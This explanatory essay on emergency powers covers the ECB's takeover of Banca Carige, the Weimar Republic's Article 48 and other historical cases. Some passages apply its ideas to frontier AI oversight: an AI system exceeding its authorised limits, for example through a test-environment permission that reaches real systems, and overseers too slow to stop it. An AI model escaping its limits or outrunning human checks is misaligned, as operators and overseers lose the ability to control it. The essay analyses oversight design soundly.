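# Emergency powers: how overseers come to command under time pressure, and what this means for AI incidents

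## Constraint, command and emergency powers

Emergency powers are legal powers that let a government or other public body act faster or go further than ordinary law allows, but only in an emergency. They matter most to bodies that normally check other people's decisions, such as parliaments, courts and regulators. In past emergencies, some of these bodies began to run what they used to check, and others lost their power to check decisions when someone else took charge. A bank provides a clear example of the difference between checking and running.

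The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the larger banks of the euro area since November 2014. Article 16 of Council Regulation 1024/2013 allows it to prohibit a bank from paying money out to its shareholders. In January 2015 it took the milder step of recommending that banks with a capital gap left over from its 2014 review should in principle pay no dividend, and added that it would take decisions bank by bank if necessary (ECB, 2015). Banca Carige, a mid-sized lender in Genoa, had a gap of €1.83 billion before it raised new capital, according to *Recent measures for Banca Carige from a BRRD and State Aid perspective* (2019). Even a ban on dividends would have left Carige's directors to decide everything else, including how to fill the gap.

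Four years later the same supervisor went much further. On 2 January 2019 the ECB (2019) announced that three temporary administrators would "take charge of Banca Carige". According to the General Court (2024), the EU court that hears such disputes first, most of the directors had resigned, but four had stayed on to handle daily business. The ECB's decision dissolved the whole board, removing those four as well.

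Constraint is the power to inspect, forbid, stop or punish what another party decides, without choosing what happens instead, as in a dividend ban. Command is the power to choose what happens and to direct the people or systems that carry it out, as in the administrators' appointment. An overseer is a body whose ordinary job is constraint, such as a legislature, court, regulator or supervisor. An operator is whoever ordinarily runs the activity, such as a ministry, bank, airline or AI developer.

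Two of Carige's three administrators were the chairman and the managing director who had just resigned. Their appointment counts as command rather than a change of personnel because it changed whom they answered to. Shareholders had elected them as directors. As administrators, they came under rules that follow the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/59/EU* (2014), the EU law on failing banks. The directive allows the supervisor to remove a temporary administrator "at any time and for any reason" and to require its consent before certain acts.

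### Vetoes, shutdowns and permissions with conditions

Montesquieu drew nearly the same line in 1748. In Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws*, he separated the power of "resolving", which is the power to ordain something or amend what others have ordained, from the power of "rejecting", which is only the power to annul it. A veto is therefore a form of constraint, and a veto-holder's approval is no extra power, since it only declares that he will not use the veto this time. Classing amendment with resolving is useful because a body that may rewrite a proposal chooses its content.

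A veto can become command if it is used repeatedly. In September 2018 the ECB refused to approve Carige's plan for conserving capital and gave the bank's board until 30 November to produce another. The board wrote the next plan, so this was still constraint, though a rough form of it. Had the ECB kept refusing until only one plan could pass, it would in effect have dictated that plan. Fixed grounds for refusal make it harder to use a veto this way. When a national authority proposes to license a new bank, for instance, the ECB may object only if the applicant fails the conditions in EU law, must do so within ten working days (extendable once), and must give its reasons in writing.

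A shutdown order seems to be the purest form of constraint. It counts here as a halt order if it stops or limits an activity but leaves repair and management to the operator. In the Carige case, Italy's stock-market regulator also issued a halt order on the day the ECB announced the takeover. It suspended trading in the bank's securities but did not go on to manage the bank or look for new capital for it.

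Some activities cannot simply be stopped. A bank that loses its licence still has depositors, and someone must decide what happens to them. So before the ECB withdraws a licence, it has to consult the national authorities and give them time to arrange a remedy, which may include resolution, the process by which a public authority restructures or winds up a failing bank. In such cases, someone has to take command straight after the shutdown. Montesquieu distrusted halting powers for a related reason. He thought a legislature should have no right to stop the executive, whose work consists mostly of "momentary operations", and he blamed the Roman tribunes' power to do so for "infinite mischief". He wanted legislators to examine afterwards how officials had carried out the laws. His objection is strong only where the stop itself does the damage. Whether or not the activity can wait, the type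 of shutdown depends on who decides what happens next. It is constraint if the operator finds the fault and proposes the restart, but the overseer has taken command if it picks the repair and assigns the staff.

Permission with conditions is the hardest of these cases, because the overseer approves an operation and changes it at the same time. A bank told to hold a certain amount of capital can comply in many ways, but a bank told to sell one division and close another has only one. The EU directive on failing banks gives supervisors both looser and tighter powers. They may require the managers to draw up their own programme of remedies with a timetable, and they may also require changes to the bank's business strategy. A bank cannot easily refuse a condition, since refusing may mean ceasing to be a bank, so a precise enough condition is an order. The number of options left to the operator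 is a fair guide to whether a condition is a constraint or a command, though it does not settle every case.

Writing on AI also blurs the distinction between constraint and command. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, defines "real-time oversight" as monitoring a task with the ability to halt, modify or override single outputs. Halting an output is constraint. The framework's example is a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a patient, which is command on a very small scale because the radiologist chooses what the report will say. The framework's "systemic oversight", which includes redesigning or retraining the AI system, is command to a greater degree. Someone with the title "overseer" may hold either power or both.

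### What emergency powers change

Every lawful emergency power has a trigger, a finding or event required before anyone may use it. Some of these powers come from a constitution. Article 16 of the French constitution of 1958 allows the president to take the measures that circumstances demand when a grave and immediate threat has interrupted the regular working of public authorities. Others come from statute, such as the bank directive, which sets out explicit steps. A supervisor first makes demands of the managers. If those demands are not enough, and the bank's finances have deteriorated significantly or it has seriously broken the rules, the supervisor may require the managers' removal and has a say over their successors. It may appoint an administrator only if it judges that replacing the managers is also insufficient.

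A third source of emergency power is claimed necessity, where an official acts without clear legal authority and argues that the danger left no choice. In 1861, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the US army and navy while Congress was not sitting, then asked it to approve the increase afterwards. A state of exception is a period when a government suspends part of the ordinary legal order to meet a threat, whichever source of power it relies on.

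Emergency powers usually change who decides, how fast, and which rights or procedures give way. Montesquieu allowed one such power. In ordinary times, he argued, liberty is at an end if the executive may imprison people who can give security for their good behaviour. But a legislature that thinks itself in danger from a secret conspiracy, or from dealings with a foreign enemy, might authorise the executive to imprison suspects "for a short and limited time". The executive would choose the suspects, and the permission would then expire. A date on which a power ends unless someone renews it is now called a sunset. Montesquieu preferred this arrangement to standing bodies with permanent powers, such as the state inquisitors of Venice. However, the legislature need only think itself in danger, and he gave nobody the job of checking whether it was right.

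The changes at Carige were similar but milder. The ECB took over the choice of directors from the shareholders. It also moved faster. After four years of reviews, plans and deadlines, it made its decision ten days after the shareholders' meeting of 22 December 2018 refused to raise new capital. Bion's *EU Court of Justice refers a case concerning ECB's takeover* reports that the EU's highest court accepted in July 2025 that the ECB's decisions had adversely affected a small shareholder's right to elect the bank's management and supervisory bodies.

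### Two routes to command

Power can shift from constraint to command in two ways. In a takeover by the overseer, the overseer begins to run the activity it was meant to check. In a displacement of the overseer, someone else takes command and bypasses the overseer, suspends it or leaves it powerless. Montesquieu feared both. He wrote that if members of the legislature also held the executive power, the two powers would be united and liberty would end. If the legislature went a long time without meeting, either the state would fall into anarchy or the executive would make the laws and become absolute.

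When a supervisor takes over a bank, the bank loses its independent checker. In August 2019 Carige's ECB-appointed administrators signed an agreement that provided for €700 million of new capital. In September the ECB judged that the capital increase was not contrary to sound and prudent management. The ECB may well have been right, but it was judging a plan that its own appointees had agreed to, and there was no second banking supervisor with a reason to disagree.

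Some checks outside the supervisor survived. Carige's shareholders still had to vote on the new capital, and did. Courts also heard complaints, but slowly. The General Court annulled the takeover in October 2022, more than two years after the administrators had left. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in July 2025 and sent the case back. In a separate action, two shareholders claimed about €880 million in damages. They had to show that the ECB had gravely and manifestly disregarded the limits on its discretion, and they failed, according to MLex's *Banca Carige shareholders lose European Central Bank damages appeal* (2026). So a takeover leaves no independent checker while decisions are being made, though judges can still review them later, when there is little left to stop.

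Displacement fails in a different way, because the overseer is still there but cannot act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people who review the actions of AI systems need good enough evidence, enough time to weigh it, the right to step in, and some way to change the result. Without these, approval is little more than a formality. The list applies equally well to a parliament. A government can take away the evidence by keeping the file secret, the time by acting before members assemble, the right to step in by suspending the sitting, and the ability to change the result by doing something that nobody can undo.

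The two failures are hard to fix together, because giving the overseer more power protects it from being displaced but also makes a takeover by the overseer easier.

An outside overseer can take over and displace an internal one in the same decision. Carige had its own supervisory committee, an internal overseer separate from the board. The ECB's decision also dissolved that committee and replaced it with three ECB appointees.

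### From threat to return

A shift of this kind has five steps, all of which Carige went through: threat, declaration, first order, control of operations, and return or failure to return.

The threat grew during 2018, when investors three times showed too little interest in the bank's capital instruments and the shareholders then rejected the board's proposal. The declaration, which is the official finding that the trigger exists, came in the same decision as the first order, which dissolved the two bodies and named their replacements. The ECB's announcement of 2 January presents the appointment as a response to resignations that same day, but the General Court dates the decision to 1 January, the day before those resignations took effect. The discrepancy bears on whether the supervisor was filling vacancies or was already moving to remove the members who resigned.

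The administrators then controlled operations for about 13 months. The directive limits an administrator's appointment to one year. The supervisor may exceptionally renew it if the original conditions still hold, and the supervisor decides whether they do. The ECB extended the administration three times, in March, September and December 2019. On 31 January 2020 the shareholders elected a new board, and the administrators handed over control the same day.

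Carige had nearly ideal conditions for a return: a written trigger, a time limit, a measurable goal and a single bank. The Daily Herald's *ECB calls in administrators to save Italy's Carige* reported that the ECB had never before stepped in this way as a supervisor. The case proves that the sequence can run to its end, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. Some emergencies stop at the third step, when the overseer only orders a halt.

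### Frontier models and loss of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop these models and offer them to customers, which makes them the operators. A government agency that has the power to inspect or forbid is an overseer. In June 2026, the US government issued an order against two of Anthropic's models.

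Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its authorised limits and its operators cannot promptly stop it. GARP, an association of risk professionals, gives an example of a system exceeding its limits, in which a permission meant for a simulated environment gives it access to the real one. If engineers cut the system off within a minute, the company has had an incident but has not lost control. A company that could stop a harmful system but chooses not to has not lost control either, and the remedy is ordinary constraint.

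The second half is largely a matter of time. GARP points out that a human supervisor of an AI system may receive more requests than anyone can examine, may be unable to intervene at machine speed, or may get a choice only after the consequential action has begun. The company's staff are then in the position of a displaced overseer, with formal authority they cannot use. Automated checks and limits on what a system may do without fresh authorisation can provide part of the oversight, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not conclude that a person must approve every action.

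Command over an AI developer therefore differs from command over a bank. Carige's administrators could run the bank because its staff followed instructions from whoever lawfully replaced the board. A government that dismissed an AI company's directors during a loss of control would gain command of the company's staff and machines, but this would not give it command of the AI system, which the staff had already failed to stop.

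## How time pressure moves decisions to those who can act first

Any overseer can face the same problem as staff who cannot stop an AI system in time, because a check is useful only if it comes before the decision takes effect. Checking takes time because someone has to gather evidence, hear the operator's side and weigh the two, and often several people have to agree. The delay usually matters little, but in an emergency the harm grows while they deliberate, and anyone able to act without their agreement has a reason to do so.

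Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), describe how this happens in a bank run. People come to believe that a manager has embezzled money, and a few cautious depositors withdraw theirs. Others hear about the withdrawals, fear that the bank will have nothing left for them, and join in. A loan from another institution can end the run, since depositors who see the bank paying out feel less need to hurry. But if an overseer wants two days to find out whether the bank is sound enough to deserve a loan, the bank may fail in the meantime. If a central banker lends the money on the first afternoon, the overseer's objection on the third day comes too late to stop the loan, though it may prevent the next one or get the central banker into trouble.

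An overseer that keeps to its usual pace therefore risks being displaced by whoever acts first. If it acts at once, it makes a decision that no one else has checked, and it may have to keep making such decisions. Quickly ordering a halt avoids both problems, but only where the activity can safely stop.

### When a fast order beats a checked one

Simple arithmetic captures the trade-off. Suppose harm accumulates at r units an hour until an order takes effect. A slow procedure with proper checks takes Ts hours and produces a wrong order with probability ps. A fast procedure takes Tf hours and produces a wrong order with probability pf. A wrong order costs L, in the same units as the harm. The expected cost is then rTs + psL for the slow procedure and rTf + pfL for the fast one, so the fast order is the better bet when

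r(Ts − Tf) > (pf − ps)L

The left side is the harm that speed prevents. The right side is the expected cost of the extra mistakes.

In a hypothetical emergency, a checked order takes 48 hours and is wrong 5% of the time, while a fast order takes 2 hours and is wrong 30% of the time. A wrong order does 100 units of harm. The fast order saves 46 hours, but its extra mistakes add 25 units of harm on average. If waiting does more than 25 ÷ 46, or about 0.54, units of harm per hour, the fast order leads to less total harm on average, even though it is wrong six times as often.

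A constant r describes a bank run poorly, because harm in a bank run leads to more harm. Suppose harm begins at 0.1 units an hour and doubles every 12 hours. Over the 46 hours it adds up to almost 26 units, just enough to justify the fast order. An official who assumed the starting rate would hold would have projected less than a fifth of the threshold and decided to wait. This is the best argument for acting early on thin evidence. It is also easy to abuse, because the person who wants to act usually supplies the estimate of how fast the harm is growing, and a slow procedure exists partly to test that estimate.

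Even when the inequality holds, it justifies only the order in question, which is much less than people in command tend to claim. Suppose the fast order works and harm falls to a steady 0.1 units an hour. Waiting 46 hours for a checked decision would now allow 4.6 units of harm, while skipping the checks would still add an expected 25 units from mistakes. The next decision should therefore go through the slow procedure, even if skipping it was right the first time. Urgency gives nobody a reason to keep control after r has fallen.

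The inequality also does not justify going further than a halt in general, because L depends on what the order does. Suppose, with the same error rates, that a mistaken halt, which the operator can reverse the next day, does 10 units of harm, while a mistaken takeover that removes the management does 400. The threshold for the halt drops to about 0.05 units an hour, and the threshold for the takeover rises to about 2.2. At rates of harm between those two, only the fast halt passes the test. Above 2.2, a fast takeover is better than waiting, but it must also be better than a halt. A halt leaves little harm for a takeover to prevent, unless the activity cannot simply stop, as at a bank.

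Faster checking also raises the threshold for bypassing the overseer. If the overseer could do the same quality of work in 12 hours, the threshold in the first example would rise from 0.54 to 2.5 units an hour, and far fewer emergencies would meet it.

### What stress does to groups

People under pressure hand decisions to others without first working out an inequality. The best-known account of how they respond is *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981), which argues that a threat to vital interests affects individuals, groups and organisations in much the same way. People take in less information, through fewer channels, and influence shifts to fewer people, higher in the hierarchy. They then fall back on the response they have learned best. The paper reviews earlier research and has no new data, so its argument is better read as a hypothesis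 that fits many studies than as a measured effect. Later writers also made the argument more pessimistic than it was. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that the original paper allowed that rigidity might be useful, as it presumably is when the threat is familiar.

A more specific explanation is that people in a hurry care more about getting an answer than about getting the best one. Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, call this desire for definite knowledge the need for closure. Some people have more of it by temperament, and circumstances can raise it in anyone. It makes people eager to settle a question as soon as possible and reluctant to reopen it afterward.

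De Grada, Kruglanski and colleagues (1999), in *Motivated cognition and group interaction*, looked for this in groups of four undergraduates, who played a company committee dividing a cash reward among deserving employees. Observers coded videotapes of the discussions. The first study measured the need for closure as a personality trait and also induced it with time pressure. Either way, a higher need for closure went with a larger share of talk about the task and fewer warm or supportive remarks. The second study compared groups whose members were high or low in need for closure as a personality trait. In the high groups, members put more pressure on each other to conform and participated less equally. The paper's evidence about domination therefore comes from differences in personality, not from time pressure.

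*Autocracy bias in informal groups under need for closure* (2003) examines which members dominate a group. Its first experiment also sorted groups by temperament. In groups with a high need for closure, a few members controlled more of the conversation, and those with an autocratic style talked more and had more influence than the others. This finding applies to emergencies only if a deadline affects a group as temperament does. A later review, *Groups as epistemic providers* (2006), cites laboratory and field research to argue that a high need for closure encourages autocratic leadership and the rejection of dissenters, whether the need comes from the members or from their situation. However, the experiments used committees of students sharing out a reward, with no overseer. They help explain how a few people come to dominate a discussion among equals, which is only part of how a regulator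 or parliament loses its ability to check those in command.

Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, found a result that does not fit the idea that stress centralises authority. If it did, they reasoned, juniors under stress should defer more and seniors should defer less. They gave each of 78 male students at a US Navy technical school a partner, who was in fact a man on videotape. Some students were told he was a lieutenant, who outranked them, and others that he was a seaman, whom they outranked. For each of 25 slides, the student chose which of two checkerboard patterns had more white, saw his partner's choice and then made a final choice. The slides had no clear right answer, and the researchers had the partner disagree most of the time. Students in the stress conditions expected tear gas to enter the room during the task (none did) and believed that their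 own final score alone would count for the team.

Stress made students more willing to give way, including those who outranked their partner. These higher-ranked students kept their own answer in 73.3% of disagreements without stress and 59.5% with it. For students whose partner outranked them, the figures were 57.0% and 41.1%. The overall effect of stress was statistically significant (p < .001). The researchers found no sign that it differed by rank (p = .79), but with about 20 students in each condition, they could have missed a modest difference.

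This is a serious problem for the idea that stress centralises authority everywhere, but less of one for the idea that it does so in governments. Driskell and Salas suggest that size may matter, because the leader of a pair has only one other person to ask, whereas the head of a large organisation has many sources of information and may retreat to a few trusted ones. The stress in their experiment was also unusual, since doing the task well did not make the tear gas go away and nobody was short of time. The earlier experiments they review had mixed results. In one, groups in a crisis accepted more of their leader's suggestions, but in another, four-person groups under stress sought more opinions and became more egalitarian.

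The finding about juniors is more troubling for oversight, since checks often depend on a junior person objecting to a senior one. Driskell and Salas describe a flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer failed to take control, despite having the evidence and the means to act. Airlines have worked on this problem for decades through crew resource management, which is training in how the whole crew works together. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) argues that such training can make responses to a threat less rigid.

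### Where decisions go in real crises

Studies of governments in crisis have mostly reported centralisation. In a 1993 article reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008), Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin accept that centralisation is common but object that the word covers several developments. A handful of leaders and close advisers may make the decisions, national government may take over from local government, or the public and parliament may accept a strong leader with special powers. They add that parliaments appear to scrutinise the response less as a crisis becomes more intense. They also describe seven other patterns, including paralysis, turf wars between agencies, and leaders who insist that the crisis is someone else's job.

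In some of their cases, urgency moved decisions downwards. In the early 1980s the Netherlands had 148 local police forces, mostly small or medium-sized, and one national force, and local commanders facing a riot often needed reinforcements quickly. Officially, they had to send a request through the mayor to the provincial governor, who would decide after consulting the Home Office. This was far too slow, so commanders called for help through their own channels and got formal permission later. On the Apollo 13 mission, flight managers on the ground at first wanted to continue towards a lunar landing after an explosion on board. The astronauts had felt the jolt and knew better how bad the damage was, and ground control gradually gave up part of its control to them.

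The 1985 disaster at the Heizel stadium in Brussels shows what can happen when decisions stay at the top. Fighting between football supporters escalated over 25 minutes and led to a crush in which 39 people died. During that time, police officers in that part of the stadium could see that something was going badly wrong. But they had no specific orders and could not reach their commander, and the chain of command did not let them contact anyone above him.

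't Hart and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on how much time people think they have and how the organisation worked before the crisis. In a rigid hierarchy with little time, they expect leaders to centralise further and the people on the ground to freeze. In a looser organisation, they expect the people on the ground to improvise, while leaders either let them or avoid responsibility. They offer these as hypotheses to test. They chose their cases to illustrate the other patterns, so the cases show that those patterns exist but not how common each is.

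So the person who can act first may be a police commander or an astronaut as easily as a president. That person's rank matters less to an overseer than one might expect. The Dutch governors lost their check on people far below them because the request for approval arrived after the event, and a parliament loses its check on a prime minister in the same way.

### The argument for deference

Posner and Vermeule, two American law professors, think that this loss is close to unavoidable and that trying to prevent it is mostly a mistake. Their 2009 article compares the US government's responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. In a serious crisis, they argue, the public demands quick action and nobody knows how bad things are. Legislators and judges know that they are less informed than the executive. If they are rational, they have "no real choice but to hand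 the reins to the executive". The article mainly describes what happens, but in an earlier book, *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argued that courts and legislators should also defer when the executive balances security against liberty.

They call this the Schmittian view, after Carl Schmitt, a legal theorist of Germany's Weimar Republic. They contrast it with a view they name after James Madison, in which the executive may act only after public debate and approval by Congress, or may take only temporary measures until Congress meets.

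In terms of the inequality, they believe that r is high and that Congress and the courts are slow, which few people would dispute. They also believe, more controversially, that pf is not much larger than ps. If legislators and judges lack the information to spot a bad order, their checking adds delay without removing many errors, and the right side of the inequality shrinks towards zero. Deference would then be correct at almost any rate of harm. Most of the disagreement is about whether checking really removes so few errors.

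Posner and Vermeule's account of Congress is less one-sided than the phrase "no real choice" suggests. After the 2001 attacks, Congress authorised military force within a week and passed the Patriot Act, which expanded powers of investigation and surveillance, by the end of October. The executive gained a great deal of power compared with earlier law, but Posner and Vermeule concede that legislators pushed back substantially on what it had asked for. In 2008 the Treasury asked for about $700 billion and very wide discretion to buy mortgage-related assets, and on 29 September the House of Representatives voted no. Stock markets fell more sharply than they had on 18 September, which had been their largest drop since the 2001 attacks. Congress then approved the core of the plan and attached oversight mechanisms, though Posner and Vermeule consider their force uncertain.

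Both sides can cite this episode. The market fall made the harm from one refusal visible, but the refusal also led to a law with more conditions than the Treasury had proposed. It seems that Congress could not easily have refused to delegate any power, but had real freedom over how much to delegate and on what terms. This fits Vermeule's own standard. In an article on emergency lawmaking, Vermeule (2008) defines a rational legislature as one that revises its view of the risk as evidence warrants and delegates power accordingly. Such a legislature would also take power back when the risk fell.

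Courts fit the theory better, at least at first. Posner and Vermeule report that judges were conspicuously silent about counterterrorism policy between 2001 and 2004. In 2003 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to closed deportation hearings, although lower courts had disagreed, which is normally a reason to take a case. The Court later became bolder. In *Hamdi v Rumsfeld* (2004) it accepted that the executive could detain enemy combatants but required that detainees get a chance to contest the facts. In *Hamdan v Rumsfeld* (2006) it ruled against the administration's military commissions, and in *Boumediene v Bush* (2008) it held that Congress could not deny detainees at Guantánamo Bay the right to have a court examine their detention. Posner and Vermeule argue that even these rulings released nobody and only produced more legal process.

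That reply is accurate, but it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Judges who stayed quiet in October 2001 did not know whether more attacks were coming. By 2004 they had three years of evidence, and the harm from each mistaken detention was growing every month. Some detainees had spent six years at Guantánamo by the time of *Boumediene*. The case for deference is strongest in the first weeks and weakens from then on, whether or not courts become less deferential.

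The executive's advantage in knowledge is also open to question. Officials see intelligence and market data that legislators do not, but they work under the same pressure. If threat narrows attention and makes juniors defer, officials make more errors just when everyone else is relying on them. 't Hart and colleagues quote the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who warned that the person in authority may not be the most competent to deal with the crisis. Posner and Vermeule accept that an executive may abuse its powers, but expect politics to restrain it more than law does. They attribute the Bush administration's milder claims of power in 2008 largely to its loss of popularity and credibility since 2001. Political restraint is real, but it comes late, and voters depend on the executive for much of what they know about an emergency.

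Schmitt had a further reason for thinking that law could not govern emergencies. *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law* (Criddle, 2010) explains that he thought nobody could anticipate the details of an emergency, so the sovereign must be free to decide both whether one exists and what to do about it. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow, because a law can leave the details open and still settle who may act, for how long and on whose finding. The EU directive that governed the Carige takeover settled these points without anticipating Carige, and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed repeated legislative votes for emergencies in general.

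The response to the 2008 financial crisis does not clearly support either side. Philip Wallach, in his book on the legality of the government's response, writes that officials "cobbled together authorities where they could find them" (quoted in the New Rambler Review's *Review of TO THE EDGE*). Schmitt's followers would expect that, but Wallach also observes that no charismatic leader claiming to speak for the whole people emerged from the crisis.

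Wallach is more critical of how long the improvisation lasted. In Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, he calls it understandable in March 2008, when the Federal Reserve was scrambling to prevent the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns, but harder to excuse after that. By September, officials had had six months to ask Congress for clearer authority, though Congress might well have refused to grant it until something larger failed.

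## States of exception and martial law

The officials of 2008 had to piece together their legal authority during the crisis. Governments that fear invasion, revolt or a deadlocked parliament have more often had an emergency law already in place. Some of these laws let a government suspend rights by decree. Others allow martial law, under which the army does work that civilian officials or courts normally do. Rome, revolutionary France, Weimar Germany, wartime Hawaii and South Korea in 2024 all gave someone such powers, and the outcomes ranged from six hours of alarm to the end of a republic. Four questions help explain the differences: who declared the emergency, who then held the power, what happened to the overseer, and who could end the emergency.

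### The Roman dictatorship

Two consuls normally led the Roman Republic. They served for one year and could block each other. In an emergency, one of them could name a dictator, usually at the Senate's request. The dictator outranked both consuls but had a stated task, most often to lead an army against a particular enemy. Consuls also named dictators to hold elections, to calm unrest or to hammer a nail into the wall of Jupiter's temple, a rite that Romans hoped would end a plague. A dictator could serve for at most six months, and Romans expected him to resign early if he finished his task. In the most famous story, which the historian Livy wrote down more than four centuries later, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC to rescue a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day.

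By custom a consul named someone else as dictator, so he lost power by declaring an emergency. He had little reason to invent one, though he might be slow to admit a real one. Livy reports that in 431 BC both consuls refused to name a dictator until the tribunes threatened them with prison.

The Roman Senate continued to meet and control public money under a dictator, who could face prosecution once he left office. Historians disagree about whether a tribune could veto his actions while he was in office. Nobody had a regular power to dismiss him, so the main safeguard was the time limit on his term.

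Carl Schmitt, the Weimar legal theorist, modeled his idea of commissarial dictatorship on these early dictators. In this arrangement, as he described it in *Dictatorship* (1921), an existing authority gives someone a specific job, and that person may set laws aside to save the constitution. In a sovereign dictatorship, the ruler instead wants to replace the constitution and claims to act for the people while creating a new one.

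Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. When Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, it was much closer to a sovereign dictatorship. Sulla had just won a civil war, and both consuls were dead. The Senate had appointed a temporary official, Lucius Valerius Flaccus, to hold elections for new ones. According to the historian Appian, Sulla wrote to Flaccus recommending a dictator with no fixed term, and offered himself for the post. The law that Flaccus then put to the people approved what Sulla had already done, including killing his enemies, and let him rewrite the laws and remake the state. Sulla had in effect declared the emergency that gave him power, and only he could decide when it was over. He resigned within about three years.

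Julius Caesar went further, in stages. In 49 BC he was dictator for eleven days, long enough to hold elections. He became dictator again the following year, then for ten years in 46 BC, and for life early in 44 BC. His opponents could no longer wait for his term to end, and on 15 March a group of senators killed him.

### The Committee of Public Safety

In the spring of 1793 France was at war with most of its neighbours, royalists had risen in the west, and one of its leading generals had just defected to the Austrians. An elected assembly, the National Convention, made the laws, while six ministers ran the government departments. On 6 April the Convention chose nine of its members to form a Committee of Public Safety to supervise the ministers and speed up their work.

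The founding decree gave the Committee the power to constrain ministers by suspending any order it thought harmful to the nation, provided it told the Convention at once. The Committee also had some power of command from its first day, because it could order urgent defence measures that ministers had to carry out without delay. The Convention set strict limits. The Committee had to report every week, had no control over the treasury, could order the arrest only of government agents, and had a mandate of one month.

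The Convention renewed that mandate month after month and kept adding to it. In July the Committee gained a general power to issue arrest warrants. In October the Convention declared that the government would be "revolutionary until the peace" and placed ministers and generals under the Committee's supervision. A law of 4 December added local officials and the deputies whom the Convention had sent to the provinces. Finally, on 1 April 1794, the Convention replaced the six ministers with twelve commissions that reported to the Committee, so the overseer had taken over from the operators in five days less than a year.

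No single step looked like a seizure of power. The December law, for example, was partly an attempt to control deputies in the provinces who had been acting violently and answering to nobody. The instruction to speed up the ministers also mattered, because it went beyond inspection. An inspector who only looks for abuses can do the job without running anything, but one who is responsible for pace will be blamed for delays and can always argue that the work would go faster without the minister.

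The Convention oversaw the Committee, kept sitting throughout, and could have refused to renew its mandate in any month. But refusing was dangerous, and a monthly vote is a weak check if members think that voting no could get them killed. In June 1793 an armed crowd had forced the Convention to order the arrest of 29 of its deputies. On 5 April 1794 Georges Danton, a leading member of the first Committee, was guillotined.

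Fear eventually turned the Convention against the Committee. A law of 10 June 1794 denied lawyers to defendants before the Revolutionary Tribunal and made death the Tribunal's only penalty. Deputies suspected that the law would also let the Committee send them to trial without the Convention's consent. On 26 June the French army won a major victory at Fleurus, which weakened the argument that the war made such measures necessary. A month later Maximilien Robespierre, the Committee's best-known member, told the Convention that there were conspirators among the deputies but did not name them. The next day the Convention voted to arrest him. It then had him executed without trial, ruled that a quarter of the Committee's members must leave each month, and in August limited the Committee mostly to war and diplomacy.

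The deputies could remove the Committee's leaders by majority vote, without a new law. They had this power all along, which put them in a better position than Caesar's opponents, but they took about sixteen months to use it.

Schmitt considered the Convention the sovereign dictator in this episode. It had postponed its new constitution until peace and ruled without one, and those it sent out to act were its agents. That describes the legal position well enough, but by the spring of 1794 the Convention was doing what one of its agents wanted. Schmitt's two categories don't capture this change because they depend on who gave the commission and for what purpose, and neither had changed.

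### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

Under Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution, if public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, the president could take the measures needed to restore them and could suspend several basic rights. He had to inform the Reichstag, the elected lower house, without delay, and had to revoke the measures if the Reichstag demanded it.

Under Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution, the president himself decided whether the conditions for using emergency powers were met. The chancellor or a minister also had to sign each measure, but the president appointed the chancellor. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used Article 48 more than a hundred times against uprisings and economic trouble. By the mid-1920s, most lawyers accepted that "measures" could include decrees with the force of law.

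Heinrich Brüning became chancellor in March 1930 without a majority in the Reichstag. On 16 July the Reichstag rejected the central part of his budget by 256 votes to 193. Ebert's successor, Paul von Hindenburg, put the budget into force that day by emergency decree. Two days later the Reichstag used its power to revoke the decrees, by 236 votes to 222. Brüning then read out an order from Hindenburg dissolving the Reichstag, as a different article of the constitution allowed. The decrees lapsed, but on 26 July, with no Reichstag in session to object, Hindenburg issued an expanded version of them.

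The election that followed in September raised the Nazi party from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats, still the largest party, had proposed the July revocation but now helped to defeat similar motions, because another dissolution might bring in even more Nazis. The Reichstag kept its veto but had good reason not to use it, and its legislative work shrank.

| Year | Emergency decrees | Statutes passed by the Reichstag | Days on which the Reichstag sat |
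|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 5 | 98 | 94 |
| 1931 | 44 | 34 | 42 |
| 1932 | 66 | 5 | 13 |

Historians usually give these figures, though their counts of the decrees vary slightly depending on what they include. When the Reichstag tried again, on 12 September 1932, it voted by 512 to 42 against Franz von Papen's government and its latest emergency decree. Papen had already put a dissolution order on the table, so the government treated the vote as void. The order's stated reason was that the Reichstag might demand that the president revoke the decree.

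Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the overseer, the Reichstag, end an emergency measure, but another article let the president dissolve the Reichstag in response. France's 1958 constitution prevents this by forbidding the president to dissolve the National Assembly while using emergency powers.

That rule might not have saved the Weimar Republic. The majority that rejected the budget in July 1930 included Social Democrats, Communists, Nazis and some conservative nationalists, who could never have written one together. The last government with a parliamentary majority had broken up in March over how to pay for unemployment benefits. The number of statutes therefore fell from 98 to 5 partly because parliament had trouble legislating and partly because the president bypassed it. Historians still argue about which came first. But in 1931 and 1932 the parties had less reason to compromise,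 since the country would have a budget whether or not they agreed on one.

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. On 28 February, the day after a fire destroyed the Reichstag's chamber, Hindenburg signed another Article 48 decree, which suspended personal liberty and the freedoms of the press and assembly. The government used it to arrest political opponents, including Communist deputies. In March, with the Communists absent, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliamentary approval.

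### Hawaii under the army

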